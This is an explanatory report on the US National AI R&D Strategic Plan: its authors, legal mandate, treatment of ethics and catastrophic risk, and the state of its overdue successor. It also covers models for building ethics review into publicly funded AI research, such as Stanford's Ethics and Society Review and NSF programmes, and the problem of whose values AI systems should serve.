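# Social, ethical and catastrophic-risk recommendations for the US national AI research and development strategy

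## What is the national AI research plan, and what can it do?

In the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the US government sets out which artificial intelligence research and development (R&D) its agencies should support. The White House published the first plan in 2016 and updated it in 2019 and 2023. It covers research that the government pays for or carries out itself, through grants to universities, projects at the national laboratories, and work inside agencies such as NASA. The topics range from computer chips and robots to the effect of AI on jobs. Since 2021, federal law has required the government to have such a plan and keep it up to date.

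The government asked outsiders what the plan should contain before the 2023 update and again in 2025. Many of the researchers, institutes and companies that responded called for more work on ethics, environmental damage and safety.

### Who writes it

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, leads the writing of the plan. Congress created the office in 1976 and has kept it small. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing background paper by the staff of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, puts OSTP's yearly funding at about $8 million and its size at 33 positions.

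An office of that size cannot by itself plan research on farming, medicine and missile defence. The plan's formal author is the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across departments. The Council's Select Committee on AI is responsible for the plan. The Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists Arati Prabhakar, OSTP's director at the time, as chair of the Select Committee. Her co-chairs came from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of university research outside medicine. A team of 27 officials drafted the update. Ten of them worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, and the others came from across government, including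 the Department of Agriculture, the National Institutes of Health and the Missile Defense Agency.

The last body is NITRD, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme, which has coordinated federal computing research since 1991. Its office provides staff for the plan and collects the public's comments. Faisal D'Souza of that office helped write the 2023 update and in 2025, under a different president, was the contact for comments on its replacement.

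The people who draft the plan come largely from the agencies that will carry it out. That probably makes the plan easier for those agencies to follow but also more cautious, since few officials will include a priority that their own agency doesn't intend to pursue.

### What the law requires

No specific law required the first two plans. Congress then passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defence bill, and the Act took effect in January 2021. The relevant section, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave a committee of federal agencies two years to develop a strategic plan with "goals, priorities, and metrics", and requires the committee to update it at least every three years.

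Congress also requires the committee's plan to set out how agencies will choose the areas of AI research that need government leadership, support long-term funding for work that crosses disciplines, and provide datasets and computing facilities. The plan must also cover education and training, and a network of AI research institutes. It must explain how agencies will support research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues".

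That last clause is the legal basis for most of what outside commenters ask for. A plan with nothing on the environment or on safety would fall short of the statute, but Congress set no minimum, so a few thin paragraphs on each subject would arguably satisfy it. The word "catastrophic" is not on the list, so anyone who wants the plan to cover catastrophic risk has to argue that it falls under "safety" or "other appropriate societal issues".

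The Act also addresses such concerns through a National AI Advisory Committee of outside experts, whose duties include advising the president on whether the government's AI programme deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues. Another duty is to follow progress towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

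### The plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

The Obama administration issued the first plan in October 2016, with seven strategies. The first Trump administration kept those seven in its 2019 update and added an eighth, on partnerships with the private sector. Most commenters worked from these eight strategies when the government next asked for advice, in February 2022.

| Strategy in the 2019 update | In plain words |
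|---|---|
| 1. Make long-term investments in AI research | Pay for basic research that may take years to bear fruit |
| 2. Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | Study how people and AI systems can work well together |
| 3. Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | Study what AI does to people and institutions, and design systems with that in mind |
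| 4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | Find ways to test systems, prevent harm and resist attacks |
| 5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | Give researchers data, computing and test sites they could not afford alone |
| 6. Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks | Agree on ways to measure how well AI systems perform |
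| 7. Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | Find out which skills the field needs and how to teach them |
| 8. Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | Share projects and costs with companies and universities |

The Biden administration's May 2023 update kept all eight of the 2019 strategies, which the Council judged "broadly" valid. It added a ninth, on international collaboration in AI research, which covers shared standards, the exchange of researchers, and work on global problems such as health and environmental sustainability. Among other changes in wording, Strategy 1 now called for "fundamental and responsible" research. The update also covered generative AI, which produces text or images and had become a public issue only months before.

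The Council lists "lines of effort" under each strategy. Strategy 1 has ten over six pages. Strategy 3, on ethics and society, has four over four pages, and Strategy 4, on safety and security, has two over two pages. Page counts are a crude measure of priority, and the Council did write that research on trust and assurance was "of particular importance". But it wrote little about what the government planned to do about AI safety.

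Much of the plan describes gaps in knowledge and says that somebody should fill them. In a short passage on long-term dangers, for instance, the Council concluded that these risks "are difficult to quantify currently and need additional research", but it did not specify an agency to do that research, an amount of funding or a date.

### ELSI and catastrophic risk

Two terms come up constantly in the recommendations.

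ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology, and also for research on them. One example in Strategy 3, the plan's ELSI chapter, is that if only wealthy hospitals can afford AI systems, the benefits will go mainly to patients who already have good care. An ELSI project might measure whether this is happening, or look for ways to make the tools cheap enough for a rural clinic. The work often needs lawyers, philosophers or social scientists alongside engineers.

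Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or lasting damage to civilisation, whatever the cause. A failure of the food supply across several countries would be a catastrophe in this sense, but an unfair hiring program can do serious wrong to thousands of people without being one. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The 2023 update briefly mentions existential risk from artificial general intelligence in the passage on long-term dangers under Strategy 4.

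The food example comes from a letter that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group whose work includes AI ethics and governance, sent to OSTP on 4 March 2022. In the letter, *RFI Response* (2022), GCRI endorsed the eight strategies of 2019 and proposed changes to all of them except Strategy 5, on datasets, which it did not comment on. It named agriculture as a crucial sector in which the use of AI could make catastrophic harm more likely. It did not describe how, but a fault in software that a large share of farms depended on would be one route.

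GCRI's eight-page letter is unusual in treating ELSI and catastrophic risk as parts of one subject. GCRI asked for research topics to be chosen with social and ethical values in mind, for attention to energy use, and for safety research that keeps pace with more capable systems.

### What a research plan can and cannot do

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. If the next plan made it the top priority, NSF could cite the plan as its reason for inviting proposals on the subject. The Energy Department could offer time on its supercomputers. OSTP could ask other agencies what they were contributing and try to keep two of them from funding the same project. Steering of this kind can matter a good deal to a field that depends on grants.

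But all of these steps use money that Congress has already granted, and the plan itself provides none. Under the Act, the agencies' committee must propose a coordinated AI budget each year for the president's request to Congress. This gives the plan a route to funding, but Congress can ignore the request. If Congress halved NSF's budget, the plan could not restore the lost grants, however strongly it recommended interpretability research.

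The plan also does not bind companies. Unlike a regulation, which creates enforceable duties, it has no rules for AI developers, so a developer that spent nothing on interpretability would not violate it. In the 2023 update, the Council explicitly left regulation and governance to other federal documents, giving the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as examples. Companies could disregard those as well, because the Blueprint is a set of principles and the Framework is voluntary.

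It is hard to tell how much the plan influences what agencies fund. In July 2024 NITRD published a progress report with examples of federal projects that address the plan's research challenges. Those projects fit the plan, but agencies might have funded them without it, and a strategy as broad as "make long-term investments in AI research" would fit almost any project in the field. Better evidence would be a narrow, unfashionable topic that agencies began funding only after the plan named it.

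Including a topic in the plan can still be useful. An official who already wants to fund research on, say, the failure of AI systems in farming can make the case more easily if the plan mentions it. The mention is likely to help most when officials are interested but lack permission, and to have almost no effect when there is no money.

### The AI Action Plan is a different document

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for an "AI Action Plan", and the White House published it on 23 July 2025. People confuse it with the R&D plan because the names are similar and OSTP led the work on it. The R&D plan deals with research, while the Action Plan lists policy actions for federal agencies across the whole field of AI, including research.

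It has three pillars, which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes in some detail:

- **Innovation.** Agencies are to remove rules that slow AI down, give researchers better access to computing and data, study the effect of AI on jobs, and build up the science of testing AI systems.
- **Infrastructure.** The main aims are faster permits for data centres, a stronger electricity grid and more American chip production.
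- **Diplomacy and security.** The government is to promote exports of American AI and tighten controls on chip exports. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST, is to evaluate the most capable models for risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons.

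The Action Plan has its own provisions on catastrophic risk, although the White House presents them as national security measures. Like the R&D plan, it is neither a law nor a budget, so agencies act on it with the powers and money they already have. The president issued three executive orders on the day of its release to put parts of it into effect. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and finds that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and for 33 the Center could not verify any result from public information.

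In the Action Plan, the White House called for a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, led by OSTP, and named priorities for it. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for investment in research that could lead to new kinds of AI, and for "fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness". Control here means keeping AI systems under human direction, and robustness means that they hold up against attack. Safety researchers had been asking for these advances for years. The Action Plan's stated reason is that the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. This argument is narrower than the safety researchers' but supports much of the same research.

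The administration seems less receptive to social and environmental questions. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its Risk Management Framework. That instruction does not apply to the R&D plan, but it suggests how the administration would treat those subjects there. However, the statute still lists "environmental" and "bias" among the plan's required topics. The administration can give these subjects very little space, but it would need Congress to change the law before it could drop them altogether.

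### Where the next plan stands

Work on the successor began before the Action Plan came out, when NITRD published a request for comments through NSF on 29 April 2025. According to the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aim was to learn how "the previous administration's" plan "can be rewritten" to make the United States the unrivalled leader in AI. The new plan was to look three to five years ahead and focus on research that industry is unlikely to fund because it promises no quick return.

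That criterion should favour ELSI and safety research, much of which is unprofitable. Yet the dozen or so examples in the notice barely cover either. They include standards, security, reliability and robustness, along with research to support American workers, but omit ethics, bias and the environment, although the notice allows other topics. In 2023, by contrast, the Council observed that a majority of the comments it received dealt with Strategy 3 or Strategy 4.

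Comments closed on 29 May 2025. NITRD's web page of AI publications, *90 FR 17835* (2025), records 332 responses. At the end of June 2026, the newest plan on that page was still the 2023 update. On 20 August 2026, Alina Maria Stan referred to "the AI plan OSTP still owes" in an article for the technology site The Next Web, Stan (2026), *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. She most likely meant the R&D plan that the Action Plan had assigned to OSTP. As of early December 2026, no successor to the 2023 update appears to have come out.

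The update is late under the statute's schedule, since the 2023 update came out on 23 May 2023 and the next was due three years later, in May 2026. The Action Plan is unlikely to count as the update, because the White House used it to ask for a new R&D plan. OSTP published a research strategy in August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), but wrote it to meet a separate requirement in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and its subject is national security across all technologies.

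Missing the deadline has few consequences. The section of the Act that sets the deadline includes no penalty for missing it, and the 2023 update itself appeared almost five months after the two years that Congress had allowed. The delay is still odd, because a research plan is a document, and the Wilson Center found that the administration did best on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by issuing one.

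The current White House has announced that it will replace the latest national plan but has not yet done so. For now, agencies take their direction from the Action Plan and from the yearly memos on research priorities that accompany the budget. The law behind the national plan, the National AI Initiative Act, may also change. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing in January 2026 partly to prepare a renewal of the act. A renewal would let Congress keep, strengthen or delete the clause on ethical, environmental and safety research.

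## How can ethics be built into publicly funded AI research?

AI researchers often consider ethical questions late, when a conference asks for a statement on social impact or a journalist finds a fault in the finished product. In its 2022 letter to OSTP, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wanted researchers to consider them from the start, in "the selection of which research directions to pursue". It wrote that ethical, legal and societal implications should be central to all work on AI and not "tacked on as an afterthought".

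GCRI criticized technical researchers for often improving what AI systems could do without much thought for the social effects, and AI governance scholars for often stopping at general principles and saying little about how to apply them. It therefore also asked for governance research that examines the technology in detail instead of treating it as a black box.

### Four choices in one proposal

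GCRI named four choices that have ethical consequences: the algorithm, its scale, the training data and the deployment. Suppose, for example, that a university team asks NSF for $1 million to build an AI system that advises emergency dispatchers on which caller should get the next ambulance.

The choice of algorithm determines which ethical ideas the system can apply. If the team trains the system to cut the average waiting time, it will tend to favour crowded districts, where an ambulance can reach many people quickly. A family on a remote farm could wait an hour without doing much to the average. A rule that nobody waits longer than 30 minutes would protect the family, but the team has to design the system to follow such a rule. (Which of the two is fairer is a dispute about values, the subject of the next section.)

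The team also has to decide how large a model to use. A large language model might follow a panicking caller better than a small program that reads the dispatcher's notes, but it would use more electricity on every call.

The team plans to train its system on five years of call records from one city. GCRI pointed out that a language system trained in English will not work in other languages, so callers who speak only Vietnamese could be worse off from the first day. The records may also understate some districts' need for ambulances. If ambulances used to reach a district slowly, its residents may have learned to drive to hospital themselves.

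The system could be deployed to advise dispatchers or to send ambulances by itself. One city could try it for a year, or a whole state could adopt it at once, in which case a single fault could affect every call centre on the same day.

All of this is easy to change in a proposal. Once the team has cleaned the data and trained the model, switching from an average to a maximum waiting time could mean redoing much of the work. This is the best argument for GCRI's position, though it is weaker for basic research. A team studying a new way to train neural networks, with no user in mind, can't say much about deployment, and guesses wouldn't be useful.

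GCRI also told OSTP where AI research should include ethics, but did not propose a procedure for including it. Funders and universities have tried reserving money for ethics research, reviewing proposals before releasing funds, and training engineers and ethicists together.

### A reserved share of the budget

The best-known precedent comes from genetics. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to sequence human DNA. James Watson, who first led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend part of its budget on studying its ethical, legal and social implications, and the programme that followed gave rise to the term ELSI. NIH initially set aside about 3 per cent of the project's budget for this work and later raised the share to 5 per cent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993.

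The agency takes the percentage out of the science budget and awards it through a separate competition. Lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists apply, and people with similar expertise judge the applications. The genome money paid for conferences, teaching materials, and studies of genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, consent to testing, and how doctors should introduce new tests. For a $100 million AI programme, 5 per cent would be $5 million.

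Critics complained that all this had little effect on policy. Researchers published their findings, but no official had the job of turning them into rules. In 1992 a House committee argued that the country needed an independent review of genetic policy. Congress did not pass a general ban on genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment until 2008, five years after the project finished. In the programme's defence, its researchers had no power to pass laws, and by 2008 Congress had nearly two decades of research to draw on.

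A reserved share of funding would probably not change the ambulance team's choices. It would pay someone else, perhaps at another university, to study dispatch systems, and the team might never read the results. Its strength is supporting research on questions that few engineering teams would ask, such as whether cities should use these systems at all. It would do more to influence research directions, as GCRI wants, if the agency had to respond to the findings before writing its next call for proposals.

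### Ethics review as a condition of funding

At American universities, Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) already review research that involves people. The boards protect participants, such as volunteers in a drug trial, but under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. If the ambulance team uses only old records with the names removed, a board might not review the project at all.

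In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, when it worked with a Stanford institute that gives grants for AI research. The procedure had five steps:

1. Applicants added a statement, usually about a page long, to their proposal. They described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, then the principles that should guide work of this kind, and finally the design decisions that put those principles into effect.
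2. The institute judged the proposals on merit and sent the ones it wanted to fund to the review panel, whose members came from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants saw the comments but not the scores.
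4. The panel met to discuss the hardest cases and decided which applicants had to respond.
5. Those applicants answered in writing or met the panel's chairs, more than once if necessary. The panel then made its recommendation and the institute, which kept the final decision, released the money.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It required a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project.

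Some applicants made specific commitments. After panellists asked whether schools might use AI tutors to replace teachers, the team building the tutors agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher is in the room. Another team, which wanted to measure stress at work, at first promised only to take privacy seriously. It eventually agreed to explain its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This safeguard is modest because an employer could buy the technology and ignore the papers.

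Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their research. Interviews with 16 researchers suggested less influence. Four could name a concrete change, including one who had rebuilt the project around privacy. Six more expected changes later because their work had barely begun, and five saw no effect.

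In 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised risks that the applicants had missed, but they suggested ways of reducing a risk in only six. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks, which was the hard part.

These results come mostly from the opinions of people who had just won a grant. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand. A few applicants had also chosen this grant programme because of the review. The trial did not test whether the projects went on to do less harm.

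The review also did not cover everything on GCRI's list. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns in the statements and comments into 14 themes, none of which is energy use, although GCRI treated scale as an ethical choice. The panel saw proposals only after the institute had picked its favourites, too late to influence the choice of research directions.

The Stanford group has continued its reviews. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to NSF from scholars at the review and at the institute that funds the research. Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent.

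One misuse case came close to the catastrophic risks that concern GCRI. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, then realised while preparing their statement that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The team consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The Stanford group later developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

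### Training engineers and ethicists together

GCRI wanted to train the people who write research proposals, since a panel can only question the proposals it receives. Under Strategy 7, it called engineers' limited grasp of ethics, law and society "a major weakness of the AI workforce". It recommended teaching engineers enough about these subjects to discuss them, without expecting them to match a trained philosopher in ethics. It also recommended teaching philosophers, lawyers and social scientists how AI works, which their degree courses seldom cover. It suggested the Technology, Management, and Policy Consortium, a network of university programmes, as a model for such courses.

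A joint programme might first give each group a course in the other's subject, then have mixed teams work on a shared problem, and then fund some of those teams to do research. A philosopher with this training could read the ambulance team's code, see that it minimises an average, and ask about the remote farm before anyone trained the model.

Ethicists who work alongside technologists may still have less influence, however. NIH has placed ethics groups inside Bridge2AI, its programme to prepare medical data for AI, and the military research agency DARPA did something similar in Safe Genes, its gene-editing programme. Technologists usually lead projects of this kind, and ethicists tend to join after the others have settled the plan. Ethics then remains an afterthought, the problem GCRI describes, even though the project employs ethicists.

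Some experts would rely less on training. *Neuroethics guidance documents*, a review of guidance on the ethics of brain research, finds that many documents favour giving scientists access to ethicists, partly because scientists would then need less experience in foreseeing problems. This is cheaper than a joint degree, but scientists still have to recognise when they need an ethicist's advice.

There is little evidence on which kind of ethics teaching works. The project page *National Science Foundation Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2) Program* describes a $400,000 grant for what would be the first national study of AI ethics education, and cites the lack of research on its effectiveness as a reason for the study. If *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) is right, the research community seems to be moving away from the interdisciplinary work GCRI wanted.

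The National Science and Technology Council's 2023 plan gives bringing ELSI into AI education and training its own heading. This fits GCRI's request, although other commenters may well have asked for the same thing.

### What NSF started, and what became of it

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to take an approach similar to Stanford's. The research ethics section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42* gave NSF until August 2024 to change its instructions to require proposals to address ethical and societal considerations where applicable. NSF must evaluate what applicants write and may consider it when deciding which proposals to fund. Applicants can easily avoid discussing these considerations, however, by stating that they foresee no problems.

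NSF first asked the public how to carry out the requirement on 27 August 2024, after the deadline had passed. It took comments until 13 December, and a new president took office in January 2025. The requirement is still law, but it is unclear whether NSF has changed its instructions.

NSF had meanwhile begun to fund research on responsible technology. Its largest recent effort was the Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) programme. In the first round, NSF and several philanthropic foundations awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams. Of these, 21 received planning grants of up to $300,000, nine received up to $75,000 for workshops, and 14 received up to $1.5 million each over three years. The 14 larger awards went to eight projects, because some projects were shared between universities.

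The programme also covered biotechnology and disaster prevention, so AI ethics received only part of the money. Vanderbilt University received a planning grant for an AI system to train emergency dispatchers, which is similar to the hypothetical ambulance project. Texas A&M University held a workshop on AI and biosecurity, and the research institute Data & Society planned a study of AI's environmental effects.

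The programme opened a second funding round on 18 April 2025. *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2025), an entry in the grants database HigherGov, lists $12 million for about 31 grants and a deadline of 8 July. Also on 18 April, NSF's director published a statement of new priorities, under which the agency was ending grants that no longer fitted. NSF's page for the programme, *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*, is now labelled "Archived" without explanation, and it is unclear whether NSF made any awards in the second round.

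A smaller NSF programme, *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)*, ended in a similar way. It supported studies of what makes researchers behave responsibly, including studies of AI ethics teaching. NSF had planned to take proposals every January, but it archived the call. HigherGov's *Ethical and Responsible Research* (2025) dates the archiving to June 2025 and lists an expected $5.4 million for 15 grants. Months earlier, the American Educational Research Association had suggested, in comments summarised on its website, that NSF build a shared library from the toolkits ER2 projects had produced.

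The full extent of the losses is not known. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Project Outline* describes an attempt, supervised by a Columbia University professor, to trace which of NSF's ethics projects have stopped since January 2025. The work covers separate grants and the ethics components of the National AI Research Institutes, university centres that NSF helps to fund. The team had already mapped the changes at NIH in some detail but found those at NSF much less clear.

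NSF may also change how it judges proposals. Reviewers now score a project's scientific quality and its "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. Stanford HAI advised NSF to extend the second criterion to possible harms, which would avoid creating a new process. In December 2025, a commission of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, recommended keeping both criteria but renaming the second "Societal Benefits", according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Reviewers could still ask about harms under the new name, but it does little to encourage this.

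### Red tape, reviewers and politics

Ethics reviews can turn into box-ticking. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that some researchers already treat ethics approval as a hurdle to clear before the real work begins. An engineer in the Stanford trial called the last round of questions "busy work". *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) recounts how an AI conference's requirement for a social impact statement became a prompt on a longer checklist a year later.

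The Stanford group began to require applicants to commit to specific design decisions, because early applicants had named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Dawson and colleagues would add a review after the research, when people can see what happened. Congress took a small step toward this by telling NSF to encourage updates in grant holders' annual reports. These remedies should help, but a national agency would find them harder to apply than a panel that knows its applicants, and an applicant to NSF who writes "no foreseeable risk" may face no further questions.

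Delay seems less serious, at least on Stanford's scale. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who helped to found the review, says he expected complaints about red tape and was surprised that everyone surveyed would take part again. But 37 per cent of the researchers whose proposals passed without a further response would do so only if they had to, and nearly all those interviewed said they would not have time for a heavier process.

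The shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to solve. David Magnus, another of the founders, says in the same interview that reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000, and NSF receives tens of thousands a year. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, doubted that NSF's ordinary reviewers could do the job, since NSF picks them for their scientific knowledge. According to its *Washington Update*, FASEB wanted a uniform process outside merit review. Stanford HAI preferred to add one or two people with the right expertise to existing panels, which it thought might take less time.

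Sorting the proposals first would make either arrangement more manageable. Bernstein and colleagues thought it could halve the number of proposals their faculty panel had to read. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes a system for conference papers in which ordinary reviewers flag possible problems and only a small ethics committee needs thorough training. The paper acknowledges that the reviewers will miss some cases. The European Union used a version of this system for its Horizon 2020 research programme. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants filled in a checklist, independent experts screened the proposals that needed it, and only serious or complex cases went on to a full assessment. A large funder can therefore organise such a system, although its experts may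 still find effects on society harder to judge than consent forms.

Events in 2025 most strengthened the worry about political capture, in which a government uses ethics funding or review to favour its own views. NSF (2025) confirmed that it had terminated grants on subjects including diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation, and that researchers could not appeal to the agency. A court injunction in June 2025 restored some of the grants. In Stanford's reviews, the risk of worsening inequality came up in 60 per cent of projects, making it one of the most common concerns after bias and misuse. A federal panel that raised the same concerns in 2025 would have been dealing with subjects close to those NSF had stopped funding. A later administration could just as easily use ethics review to block research it disliked.

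In reply, Bernstein and colleagues recommend a panel of respected people from many fields, with published principles, and note that a researcher who fails the review can seek money elsewhere. That last point is reasonable for a small fund at one university but much weaker for NSF, because many academic fields have no other funder of that size. Leaving the reviews to universities would give the federal government less control over them, but standards would be uneven.

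Legal requirements offer some protection. In the same guidance, NSF said it would keep running the programmes to widen participation in science that Congress had explicitly required. A fixed share for ethics research, like the genome project's 5 per cent, should therefore be harder to cut than a programme that an agency can archive on its own authority. But NSF missed its legal deadline for adding ethics to its proposal instructions, and had not asked for comments by then.

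## Whose interests and values should publicly funded AI serve?

A review panel can ask whether a research project might hurt someone. That question is harder when every version of the project leaves someone worse off, because somebody then has to decide whose interests come first. In an ambulance system, for example, faster help for a crowded district can mean slower help for a remote farm.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) raised this problem in its 2022 comments on Strategy 2, which covers collaboration between people and AI systems. The 2016 plan had called for research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. GCRI agreed that this was important but asked "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" It feared that the gains would go to the few people who control advanced AI tools.

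### One user or everyone

GCRI argued that a system for one person needs a fundamentally different design from a system for society as a whole. It drew on work by one of its own researchers, Seth Baum. His paper *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a driverless car whose passenger may want to go fast, while nearly everyone else would rather it saved energy. The paper cites a study that found a driverless car's energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13 per cent depending on how engineers program it.

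A self-driving car can learn to serve its passenger by watching the passenger, but to serve society it has to take account of people who will never ride in it, including some not yet born. Its designers must then settle what Baum calls standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them into one instruction for the car).

The choice of how to measure people's values can alone change which values an AI serves. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If her car copies her driving, it will speed, but if it gives her a questionnaire, it will save energy. Either car could be described as following her values. Studies of how much people care about the future have the same problem. Across 41 of them, estimates of the rate at which people discount future gains and losses ranged from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future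 worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing.

Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it can't consult anyone until someone has told it whom to consult and how.

This matters more for public research than for most commercial products. The passenger usually pays for the car, but most of the taxpayers who fund a federal grant will never use the result.

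### Three groups and no winner

Combining people's preferences is hard even when designers know exactly what everyone wants. Suppose the ambulance team asks three equally large groups to rank three rules for the system: aim for the shortest average wait, promise that nobody waits longer than 30 minutes, or always send help to the sickest caller first.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
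|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | Shortest average | 30-minute limit | Sickest first |
| Farm families | 30-minute limit | Sickest first | Shortest average |
| Heart patients | Sickest first | Shortest average | 30-minute limit |

City residents and heart patients prefer the shortest average to the 30-minute limit, so the average wins that vote by two groups to one. The limit beats sickest-first by the same margin, because city residents and farm families prefer it. But sickest-first beats the average, because farm families and heart patients prefer it. Each rule loses to one of the others, so the majority has no favourite. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Baum uses an abstract version of it.

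The team could hold two votes in a row, but then whoever sets the order of the votes could choose the winning rule. If the first vote is between the average and the limit, the average wins and then loses to sickest-first. If the first vote is between the limit and sickest-first, the limit wins and then loses to the average.

Asking how strongly each group feels would break the deadlock. Suppose each group gives its favourite rule 10 points. The city residents, who don't mind much which rule is chosen, give their second and third choices 9 and 8. The farm families give theirs 5 and 0, and the heart patients give theirs 3 and 2. Sickest-first wins with 23 points, against 21 for the limit and 13 for the average. If the city residents gave 5 and 0 instead, without changing their order of preference, the limit would win with 17 points, against 15 for sickest-first. Nobody can check whether one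 group's 10 means as much as another's, and every group has a reason to exaggerate.

Not every disagreement is circular like this, and often one option beats all the others. But the problem is awkward for GCRI, which wanted AI design to include the common good of society, because Baum himself concludes that society has no single combined view for an AI to follow. It therefore works better to require a funded team to say openly what it takes the common good to be than to treat the common good as a standard the team can meet.

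People could also rig such a system by changing what society wants, or even who belongs to it, as Baum discusses in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. A more ordinary worry is that alignment methods often combine people's values implicitly or indirectly, as Kevin Baum (a different researcher) and Slavkovik find in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on the averaged ratings of paid reviewers has already decided who counts and how to combine their views. The government could ask federally funded teams to report those choices, which would take them very little effort.

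### Shift schedules and news feeds

One of GCRI's two examples of AI that serves its owners at other people's expense is software that sets low-paid workers' shifts from last-minute data. A shop that expects rain can cut its afternoon staff that morning, which saves on wages but leaves employees unable to arrange childcare or a second job.

GCRI's source was Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Later studies support its concern about unpredictable shifts but suggest that the employer's goals matter as much as the software. In an experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores, sales rose by about 7 per cent where managers made schedules steadier (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018, *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*). *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) found that workers' sleep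 and financial security improved under a Seattle law requiring large retail and restaurant employers to announce shifts two weeks ahead. Neither study tested AI, but workers would probably be better off if scheduling software had to give them advance notice of shifts, and Gap's results suggest that the employer need not be worse off.

GCRI's other example is social media recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. It wrote that they increase engagement by promoting extremist politics. The evidence for this is more mixed. GCRI cited Whittaker, Looney and colleagues (2021), who tested three platforms in *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* and found amplification of extremist content on YouTube but not on Reddit or Gab. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023)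 gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, and those users' political attitudes hardly changed.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's ranking showed people more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. The ranking was based on their clicks, and using their survey answers instead would have produced a different feed. Baum's example of the environmentalist who drives fast shows the same gap between what people do and what they say they want, but on Twitter it affects millions of people.

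### Young workers' jobs

In 2022, GCRI was concerned about workers whose schedules AI sets. Many people now worry that AI may replace workers, particularly those starting out in office jobs.

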